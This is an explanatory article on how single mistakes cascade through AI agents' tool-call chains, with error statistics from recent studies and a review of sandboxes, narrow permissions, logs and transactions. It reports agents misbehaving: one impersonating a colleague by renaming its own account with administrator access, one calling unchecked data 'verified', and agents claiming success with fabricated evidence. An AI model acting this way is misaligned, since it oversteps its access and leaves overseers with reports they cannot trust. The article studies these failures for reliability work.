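# Cascading failures in AI agents' tool-call chains, and how sandboxes, narrow permissions and action logs limit them

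## What a tool-call chain is and where its state lives

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that lets it choose and run tools repeatedly until a task ends. A tool can be nearly anything that software can operate, such as a command line, a web search, a database or a payment service. Companies use agents to write code, administer servers, clean data and answer customers. A tool call is one request to run a tool, including its arguments and result. A run is the sequence of an agent's steps on one task.

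Most steps in a run build on earlier ones. The agent edits the file it has just found, or pays the person whose record it has just looked up. An early mistake can therefore spoil much of what follows, and some of the resulting changes are irreversible. Engineers can limit the damage with sandboxes, narrow permissions, saved copies, logs of every action, and ways to delay or offset a change. Most of these methods are older than language models. How much each one helps depends on where in the system the mistake has ended up.

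### The agent loop

The model does not execute anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the division of labour: the model produces a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the output returns to the conversation. Engineers call the surrounding program the harness. One pass through the loop goes like this:

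1. The harness assembles the context, which is the text that the model reads before each step. It contains the instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the run's earlier calls, results and statements.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The harness runs the operation, on the same machine or by contacting a service elsewhere.
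4. The harness adds the request and its result to the context and queries the model again.

The run ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows such a pass through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests the shell command `cat README.md` to read the file. The harness runs it and appends both the command and its output to the previous input, so the new input begins with an exact copy of the old one. OpenAI chose this design so that its servers could reuse the computation already done on that identical beginning. Because the old input is kept, text that enters the context at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, and the model rereads it at every step in between. A single user message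 can set off hundreds of calls. When the text grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and a false belief might survive there after the tool result that contradicts it has dropped out.

Harnesses check requests before running them, but they usually check only the form. The compact harness in *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) validates the tool's name and the shape of every argument. If a call fails this check, the harness sends the model a rejection and leaves the environment untouched. This catches a misspelt tool name or a missing field, but not a customer number with two swapped digits, which still has the right shape. Such errors are common enough that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on the limitations of agents, makes errors in calling tools and filling in their parameters one of its six clusters of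 failure.

### A refund to the wrong customer

Suppose a customer returns an item to an online shop and asks the shop to refund her and close her account. An AI support agent looks up the order, and the result shows customer 4817 and a payment of $120. The model then writes the customer number as 4871 in its plan for the rest of the run. The agent refunds $120 to customer 4871, closes that customer's account record, and emails the address in the record to confirm both.

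| Step | What the agent does | Earlier results it uses | Where the change sits | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the order | None | Context | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Notes customer 4817 as 4871 | Customer number from step 1 | Context | Correct the text |
| 3 | Refunds $120 to 4871 | Amount from step 1, number from step 2 | Payment service | Offset, at a cost |
| 4 | Closes record 4871 | Number from step 2, confirmation from step 3 | Shop's own database | Restore a saved copy |
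| 5 | Emails 4871 | Confirmation from step 3, address from step 4 | Recipient's mailbox | None |

Step 2 is the first mistake, meaning the earliest step in the run that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The correct number was already in the context when the model wrote the incorrect one. If the order database itself had listed 4871, the agent would have read its evidence correctly, and whoever entered the number would have made the first mistake. Steps 3 to 5 form the cascade, which is the set of later errors that result from an earlier one. Each is a sensible action for customer 4871, given the plan.

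Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a system that treats an agent's whole task as one unit for approval and recovery, make this kind of dependence exact. They draw an arrow from one event to another when information or state from the earlier event influences the arguments, content or decision of the later one. The dependency set of an action, Dep, contains every event from which a path of arrows leads to it. In the example, where the agent closes an account only after the refund has gone through:

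- Dep(refund) = {lookup, misreading}
- Dep(closure) = {lookup, misreading, refund}
- Dep(email) = {lookup, misreading, refund, closure}

The misreading belongs to all three sets. But someone who inspects only the email call finds a real customer's address and a true statement, since the shop did pay that customer $120 and close the account. They have to follow the arrows back to the lookup to see the mistake. Chen and colleagues base their case for checking whole tasks on this problem. In their example, an agent reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for a team channel. The key may leak even though there is a good reason for every call.

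### Context, local state and external systems

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that can return an agent to an earlier point in its work. The paper distinguishes three kinds of state: the model's context, the files and processes on the agent's machine, and the state that outside services hold. A mistake can occur in any of the three, and repairing one leaves the others unchanged. Rewinding the conversation to the moment before step 2 would remove the number 4871 from the context but would not bring back the $120.

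The context is the cheapest place to make a repair, because it is only text. Someone has to notice the mistake first, of course.

Local state is the files, processes and settings inside the environment that the agent's operator controls. In the example, the shop keeps its account records in a database inside this environment, so the closed record is local state. The operator can save a copy of this state (a snapshot) and restore it later (a rollback). The snapshot has to be complete because the file system and the memory of running processes depend on each other, as *DeltaBox* (2026) points out in presenting a fast snapshot method. If the shop restores only the database file, the running database program may still hold the closed version of the record in memory. If it restores only the program's memory, that memory will refer to files that have since changed.

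A change outside that environment is an external effect. The agent can act on the outside system only through the functions that the system's owner offers, so the owner's rules determine whether the effect can be undone. There is almost no way to undo a refund. *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the payment company Stripe, gives merchants a very short window to cancel; after that, a merchant who wants the money back must create a new charge for the customer. Adyen's *Can I reverse a refund?* states that refunds are final and suggests either a new authorisation on the card or, for bank payments, having the customer transfer the money back. The shop may well recover its $120 in one of these ways, but doing so will take staff time, and customer 4871 may refuse to pay. A new action that offsets an earlier one in this way is called a compensation.

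The email is harder to undo. According to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*, an Outlook user can recall a message only if sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not opened it. A shop's customer is outside its organisation, so the shop cannot recall the email. It can send an apology, but the original message stays in the customer's mailbox. If an outside provider held the account records, as at many companies, the closure would also be an external effect, and the shop could reopen the account only if the provider offered that function.

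*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) made these distinctions for databases. It sorted actions into unprotected ones, which need no undoing; protected ones, which the system can and must undo if it abandons the work; and real ones, which nobody can undo. Gray's examples of real actions were operations on cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. The order lookup is unprotected, the closure of the record is protected, and the email is real. The refund is also real in Gray's sense, because a later charge adds a second payment without erasing the first. Present-day agents handle real actions poorly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback of any kind was rare and rollback of external effects was rarer.

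### Fault, error and failure

In everyday language, "mistake" can mean a cause, the wrong state it leaves behind or the resulting harm. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) use a separate term for each. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

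In the refund example, the fault is whatever made the model swap the digits, perhaps a weakness in copying numbers that does no harm until a particular input triggers it. The error is the "4871" in the context. The failure comes at step 3, when money goes to the wrong person. Between steps 2 and 3, a check can still catch the error with little effort before it causes a failure. If the agent looked up the order again and overwrote the number, the customer would never learn that anything had gone wrong. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent when it is present but no message or signal has revealed it. The error here stays latent to the end because every tool reports success.

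They also explain how an error spreads. When one component sends a wrong result to another, the sender's failure is a fault for the receiver. The payment service works correctly, but it receives a wrong number, so its records are wrong from then on. The same happens at the account database. One misreading has now produced errors in the context, the payment service and the account database, and correcting the context doesn't fix the other two.

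Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, applied this vocabulary to 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. They traced each failure back to its earliest fault. In 71 runs that fault first corrupted the agents' plans, beliefs or other working knowledge, and in only 2 it first corrupted files, databases or services. This suggests that most mistakes begin in text, as the refund mistake does. However, a language model did the annotation, with no human check on agreement. The tasks were also limited to question answering and programming in closed environments, and in 92 of the runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the figures provide hardly any evidence about where mistakes end up.

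Wang and colleagues describe a separate run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Of the agent's 98 actions in the run, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. Its belief that Alex had received the question was stored in its context, so a restart would have cleared the belief but left the account renamed.

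### What the protections would do in the example

A sandbox restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It would keep a stray command away from the shop's other systems, but it wouldn't block the refund, because the agent needs the payment service for its work. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its present task needs. This could confine the agent to the account of the customer who wrote in, and the refund to 4871 would then fail. An action log, a lasting record of every tool call's arguments, authority, outcome and time, would let an investigator see that the lookup returned 4817 and the refund went to 4871. A transaction makes a group of actions take effect together or not at all. It would keep the refund, the closure and the email provisional until a check had compared the two numbers.

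A commit is the moment when a provisional change becomes durable or visible to others. The account closure commits when it enters the shop's live database, and the email commits when it is sent. A staged effect is an external effect that the system holds back until it has checked the steps that led to it. Staging suits the email well because a few minutes' delay does the shop no harm and the email can't be recalled once sent.

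Two further mechanisms, write-ahead logs and idempotency keys, deal with interruptions. With a write-ahead log, the harness records each intended action before carrying it out. If it crashes after sending the refund request but before receiving confirmation, the log shows on restart that the refund may already have gone out. An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once, so a retry with the same key would not refund the $120 twice. Wang and colleagues note that agents complicate this because the model writes the request anew, and a key derived from the original wording may no longer match. Even a matching key would not correct the swapped digits, so the refund would still go to the wrong customer, 4871.

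## How one mistake makes the next more likely

The refund agent misread one number and then took three wrong actions because of it. In a longer run, there are more steps where a first error can occur and more later steps it can affect. Starting with a model in which errors do not spread helps show how much the spreading adds.

### Independent errors

If every step has the same probability p of being wrong, whatever happened before it, the chance of n correct steps in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, a run of 28 steps has no errors about 43% of the time, and a run of 100 steps has none about 5% of the time.

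In this model, a slightly lower error rate allows much longer flawless runs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that the chance of a flawless run falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(1 − p) steps, or about 23 steps at an error rate of 3%, 69 at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. The paper uses the formula only as an illustration, because its own experiments showed that the error rate does not stay constant.

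### Errors in bursts

In the next simplest model, a step's error rate depends on the step before it. The rate is a after a correct step and b after a wrong one. Errors are independent again if a and b are equal, and come in bursts if b is larger.

If a step is wrong with probability a after a correct step and b after a wrong one, then the long-run share of wrong steps, w, satisfies w = (1 − w)a + wb, which gives w = a/(a + 1 − b). A run of consecutive wrong steps ends after each step with probability 1 − b, so its mean length is 1/(1 − b).

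In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues estimated both rates from 2,518 recorded runs. Of these, 1,851 were computer-use tasks, which an agent solves by typing commands in a terminal, 565 were software-engineering tasks, such as repairing faults in real code repositories, and 102 were data analyses in biology. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Human annotators labelled every step in the first two groups as correct or incorrect. Two annotators also searched each run independently for its first mistake, and agreed fairly well on where it was (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

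| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate after a correct step (a) | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Error rate after a wrong step (b) | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of wrong steps, from the model | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Mean length of a burst, from the model | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Mean length if errors were independent | 1.05 steps | 1.13 steps |

A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The bursts are short, but because each step is labeled separately, a burst counts as over once a step is correct, even if the damage remains. The refund agent's next step could be correct without recovering the $120.

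For a given share of wrong steps, bursts concentrate the errors in fewer runs, so more runs are flawless, but those with one error tend to have more. If the errors that software-engineering agents make on 4.8% of steps were independent, only about 25% of 28-step runs would be flawless, compared with 43% in the two-state model.

These rates depend on what counts as an error. The annotators marked a step as an error only if it changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from a solution. An agent that takes four steps to carry out one bad plan may therefore collect four errors, which raises b. But reading a file never counts as an error. If an agent makes a mistake, reads a file and then builds on the mistake, the last step counts as an error after a correct step, so the figures don't show the link between the two errors.

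### New mistakes, inherited mistakes and recovery

Rahman and colleagues had a language model read the runs and sort 6,967 mistakes into root faults, which were new, and mistakes that followed from earlier ones in a cascade. Faults in carrying out actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of the total. Only 35% of these action faults were root faults, so an engineer who counts error messages will mostly be counting the effects of earlier mistakes. Among faults of reasoning, such as a false assumption about the code, 69% were root faults.

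Root faults fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Some of that decline is unavoidable, because the first mistake in a run is a root fault by definition, and later mistakes have more previous mistakes they could follow from. A second model disagreed with the first fairly often about which mistakes were root faults (kappa 0.64).

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment: in code repair, a failing test exposes an error and a passing test confirms the fix, while a terminal task often provides neither signal. Within each domain, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not.

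The study's other figures imply that agents solved about 77% of the software-engineering tasks in which the annotators found no mistake, so a mistake lowered the success rate by only about 5 points. For computer use, they imply a success rate of about 51% without a mistake and about 32 points lower with one. This fits the explanation from feedback, but the two domains differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the feedback while keeping the task the same. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results as directional.

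### Spreading errors or hard tasks

None of this yet shows that one error causes the next. The same pattern appears when errors do not spread at all but some runs are harder than others. Suppose half of all runs never go wrong, and in the other half each step is wrong with probability 20%, independently of the rest. In the pooled data, the error rate after a wrong step is 20%, because every wrong step comes from a hard run. After a correct step it is only 8.9%, because more than half of the correct steps come from runs that never err:

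(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.9 ≈ 0.089

The labels that Rahman and colleagues published show signs of such differences. With their rates, the two-state model predicts that about 18% of computer-use runs of average length (31 steps) contain no wrong step, but 55% of the actual runs had none. In software engineering, the model predicts 40%, and the actual figure was 54%. Run lengths vary, and short runs are more often flawless, but this can hardly explain the gap in computer use. Some runs must be more error-prone than others from the start.

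The model's estimate is close to the actual share of wrong steps, which was 4.3% in software engineering and 10.9% in computer use. This isn't evidence for the model, since an agent enters a burst about as often as it leaves one in any long record, which makes the formula for w roughly right whatever causes the bursts.

Still, a simple mixture of flawless runs and uniformly bad ones does not fit the computer-use figures either. The bad runs would have to be wrong at 58% of their steps from the beginning, so their first mistake would typically come at the first or second step. In the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came around step 7 in computer use and step 14 in software engineering. So something seems to change during a run. The first mistake may cause the change, or the agent may have reached the hard part of the task.

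Figures on retries raise the same difficulty. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) models an agent that retries a task with its failed attempt still in the context, using one success rate for the first attempt and a lower one for all later attempts. One coding agent solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Independent attempts would have reached 98.6%, and Yang attributes the 17.4-point gap to the contaminated context. But two agents that started every retry afresh also fell short of the rate predicted for independent attempts, by 35 and 37 points after five attempts. Yang attributes those gaps to tasks that are hard every time, and such tasks may well explain the 17.4-point gap too.

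### Planting a mistake on purpose

Experiments can avoid this problem by running the same task with and without a particular mistake. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) reports such an experiment on tool calls. When an agent asked for the weather in London, for example, the harness might silently change the city to Manchester before running the call and return Manchester's weather. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven older models, such changes raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the agent made at least one call and every call passed validation, the increase was 44.7 percentage points.

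The agents seldom corrected a wrong input that looked valid. This does not show that they made further mistakes, because an uncorrected wrong city is enough on its own to make the answer wrong.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did the opposite and removed a mistake. Its agents handled refunds, orders and stock in a simulated online shop. The researchers collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, on tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. For each run, another model chose one step and proposed a different action. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue alone. As a control, they restarted the run from the same step with the original action.

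With Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 diagnosing models, the new action raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the control, so a single action often decided how the rest of the run went. That action was usually not the last one. When the researchers let a strong model change only the final step, it scored 17.1 points lower than when it could choose which step to change. The effect might be smaller elsewhere, because these were small agents and the researchers had selected failures that recurred. In five of the 62 runs, no model found a repair.

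Both experiments concern mistakes that later steps build on, but a mistake might also make a model less accurate at work that does not depend on it. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving a model a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 words. Each turn supplies one word, and the model must add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

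Sinha and colleagues then replaced a chosen fraction of the earlier answers in the model's history with wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as they added more errors. Using a larger model did not prevent the drop. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when the history was free of errors, but became less accurate when it contained them. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a record full of errors with more errors.

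One mistake may make the next more likely partly because models copy what is already in their context. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 once the context contained the call and its error message. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the text of the call itself accounted for 83% of the effect.

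Instructing the model not to repeat the failed call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt, as Yang recommends, made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model then had the same context that had produced the failed call. Replacing the call's text with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the copying effect. The effect weakened with model size, and the largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

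### Whether reasoning models still show the effect

Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, do better on the running total. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their chains of thought did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to verify their earlier totals worked less reliably, because it used up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

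Some recent reasoning models still show the effect. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and instructed them to check these solutions first. On competition mathematics, most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. The proprietary models lost far less. With one wrong solution in the context, the change in GPT-5's accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 6 across four sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 4 points. Labelling the solution as wrong did not generally restore the lost accuracy.

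These findings are compatible. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its earlier answers and recompute the total from the list of words, as the Qwen3 models seem to have done. In the mathematics experiment, the models had to read the wrong solution to check it. An agent is more like the models in the mathematics experiment, because it has to read what it has already found and done to do its job. But that experiment didn't test tool calls, and several generations of models have appeared since GPT-5.

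Some evidence comes from more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimate that this describes roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. These are rough judgements from written notes. Planted errors, though, may not resemble natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial mistakes learned to correct those mistakes but not the ones they made themselves.

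### Longer tasks

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured how success declines as tasks grow longer, analysing 10,664 runs by nine older models on four kinds of artificial task. The formula for independent errors fit the decline better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

It does less well on the task most like an agent's work, in which the model follows a hidden chain and has to call a tool to discover each link. If errors were independent, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at 8 steps. Three of the larger models did much worse than that, while GPT-4o-mini, which had already dropped to 0.20 at 8 steps, did not:

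| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Each entry is probably based on only about 15 runs, since every value is a multiple of one fifteenth. Even so, the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance. Spreading errors may not fully explain it, because they can't affect a run that has had no errors yet. The growing context could also make each new step harder.

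Mittal tested that possibility on the other three kinds of task by shortening the context while keeping the number of steps the same. Success declined faster, and Mittal attributes the decline to the number of steps rather than the length of the text. However, the shortened context also left out some of the agent's earlier work, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of length. On Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, models instead lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns. That task requires only the latest total from earlier turns. Shortening the history probably helps when it removes old errors, but hurts when it removes something the agent still needs.

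Accuracy per step also declined within Mittal's long runs, from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Part of this decline occurred because later steps built on earlier errors. In one task, the model applies a series of edits to a string, so one early mistake makes every later result wrong, even if the model performs the remaining edits correctly.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. They measured a task's length by the work it requires, so a short task did not count as long because an agent repeated itself. As tasks grew longer, success held steady or declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply, at a point that varied considerably between the four domains.

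One paper's seven categories of failure include the accumulation of earlier errors. In its database example, an agent builds an intermediate table without filtering out deleted records, and every later analysis reuses that table. A sharp drop in performance as subtasks are added does not prove that errors accumulate this way, though, since the added subtasks might be harder than the original ones.

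Current models still do worse as sequences get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models that write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one stage has to set off the next. On one task, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.1 inside the Claude Code harness, scored only about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less inside the Codex harness, so the decline depends on the surrounding program as well as on the model.

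### Failures without a first mistake

A cascade needs a first mistake, and many failed runs do not seem to have one. Annotators marked no step as wrong in 588 (43%) of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. The share was 50% in software engineering, 43% in computer use and 28% in biology. Rahman and colleagues interpret these runs as failing gradually through several weak decisions.

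This is plausible, but the labels cannot confirm it, because a run would also land in this group if the annotators overlooked a mistake or if the agent worked sensibly but ran out of steps. In either case, the two error rates cover only some of the ways agents fail. A check for a single wrong action would miss a run that went wrong gradually, and an operator who wanted to restore the state from before the first mistake would have no obvious point to return to.

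## Why mistakes go unnoticed and uncorrected

When the refund agent paid customer 4871, the correct number was still in its context. Many recorded failures are similar. Wang and colleagues searched their 95 failed runs for evidence that contradicted the mistaken belief or action and appeared before the failure became visible. They found such evidence in 68 runs (72%), and in 32 of those it was already present when the agent made the mistake.

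### Evidence in plain view

The runs came from six systems in which several agents work together, and 88 of them belong to Who&When, a public collection of failed question-answering runs. In those 88, the mistake entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the wrong result appeared after a further 67% of the run. The agents therefore usually had time to act on the evidence, but they did so in only 7 of the 68 runs. In another 60 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence it had. In 41 of these, an agent received the evidence and nobody mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

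The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" had contradicting evidence on its screen twice. After the renaming, the user directory listed two people called Alex Turner. Later the agent opened a conversation with a colleague named Mike Chen, whose name was in the header, and wrote a message beginning "Hi Alex". It then waited for 81 turns without comparing the name in the header with the name in its instructions.

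Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in a larger sample with human checking. They studied 1,794 runs, 1,184 of them failures, on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each ran in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, then two people reviewed every failed run and settled the final labels. The reviewers looked for the error that determined the failure, which need not be the first mistake. In 58% of the failures, the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread available information. In 33% it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9% something in the environment blocked it.

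The most common cause (31%) was an assumption the agent had not verified. One agent had to create a shared folder and received the message `sudo: not found`, which means a program for running commands as administrator is not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder in the wrong place.

### Errors without an error message

Agents respond to error messages far more reliably than to wrong content. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted one fault per run while six models worked on 24 tasks in simulated services such as travel booking and share trading. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They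 also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where nothing was wrong, so some of the detections probably happened by chance.

Kraishan then instructed two of the models to check the result of every tool call. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action more often, with no difference in recovery. The study used older models and counted a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't write about it.

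Rahman and colleagues report that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. When agents did notice a mistake, it was usually because the environment printed an error.

The first visible sign of a mistake can come many steps after it. In half of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, and by about step 12 the run had passed a point from which it never recovered. The first visible sign came around step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In one example, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked. It wrote every page in the wrong directory and saw the first error at step 23, when Git reported that it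 was not in a repository.

The delay can be longer in desktop work. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 619 failed runs in which agents operated several applications, such as spreadsheets and calendars. Errors became explicit a median of 17 steps after the agent made them. In 60% of the runs where the error became explicit, it did so only at the final step.

A failed run can also end without any sign of trouble. In Rahman and colleagues' study, about 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that the annotators had labelled correct. That figure includes runs in which the annotators found no wrong step. If those runs are excluded, the study's published shares imply about 41% in software engineering and 78% in computer use.

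### Noticing a mistake without repairing it

Something flagged a problem in 29 (31%) of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated. In 34 runs the agents responded in some way, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses removed the wrong state, and only four removed part of it. The typical loop goes like this:

1. An agent writes a false belief into its plan or notes.
2. Actions that rely on the belief fail or repeat.
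3. The agent that directs the others detects the repetition and makes a new plan.
4. The new plan changes the next action but keeps the false belief.
5. The run gets stuck again in a slightly different way.

If the refund to customer 4871 had failed because that customer had no card on file, the agent might have given the same customer store credit instead.

Wang and colleagues found that no response worked partly because of how they selected their cases. They looked only at failed runs and recorded the earliest fault in each whose consequences reached the failure, which excluded any mistake the agent had fully repaired. In 11 runs, human annotators had previously marked an earlier mistake as decisive, and in most of these the agent had later repaired it.

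Studies that include successful runs show agents correcting many more of their errors. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, identified 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks, and the agents corrected 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The share corrected was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error that the agent overcame.

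Successful recoveries were also short, with a median of 5 steps against 12 for failed attempts. Once a failing run had passed the point from which it never recovered, agents mostly kept working:

| What the agent mainly did next | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
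| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Some agents noticed an error but misdiagnosed it and repaired the wrong problem, which wasted more steps than any other behaviour. Agents fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually starting at or after the point of no recovery, so an agent's report of success is least trustworthy when a run has gone badly.

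Zhao and colleagues also found that in 92% of successful runs, but only 37% of failed ones, the agent responded to at least one error signal before recovery became impossible. This suggests that acting on errors matters a great deal, though some of the gap probably exists because a successful run never reaches that point, so its agent has the whole run to respond.

Hu and colleagues tested recovery more directly by returning agents to their own failed runs. The researchers fixed any unrelated earlier errors, replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the decisive mistake, and let the agent continue without warning it. None of the six agents recognised more than 44% of the errors at any starting point. Averaged across agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it did not. When agents recognised the error but still failed, they often left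 the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

GPT-5.5 did best, but even with three attempts it completed at most 25.5% of these cases. It had completed 85% of the shorter tasks from which Hu and colleagues built their workflows. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the inherited error, because the recovery test uses longer tasks that the agent had already failed once.

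Kraishan's results also suggest that noticing a fault helps an agent recover only a little. For the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed it. When the analysis also accounted for differences between models, the ratio fell to 1.3, an effect small enough that it could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that noticing made little difference within each domain.

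Training can more easily improve how well an agent recognizes mistakes than how well it repairs them. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 8,577 verified recoveries, which raised its recognition of errors from 19.9% to 35.2%. But when it took control 20 or more steps after the mistake, it still completed none of the tasks that its untrained version had failed. By then the agent may no longer have the evidence it needs to diagnose the mistake, because it keeps only the 20 most recent screenshots.

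Automatic repair has a similar limit. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that returns a flagged run to an earlier point and tries again. Rerunning from that point without guidance rescued 16% of runs. In a small test with planted faults, every alarm about the agent's behaviour led to a repair attempt, but retrying worked only when the agent had drifted from its goal (4 of 5 cases). When a tool was broken, the retry fetched the same broken result. The alarms did end looping runs after 10 steps instead of 30.

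### Which controls would have reached the mistakes

For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues also asked which controls could have both observed the mistake and acted on the state it affected. Several controls could qualify for the same run, and one counted as the most direct. The main ones were:

| Control | How it works | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was most direct |
|---|---|---|---|
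| Independent judge | A separate model reads evidence that the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | Goal, limits and acceptance criteria stay fixed from the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Rechecking the environment | The agent confirms a belief against the real state before relying on it | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall rule | The harness stops or escalates a run that makes no progress | 38 (40%) | 14 |
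| Source records | The system stores a fact only together with its source | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | A person can veto an action | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Fixed rules block forbidden calls | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | A program checks the result | 20 (21%) | 8 |

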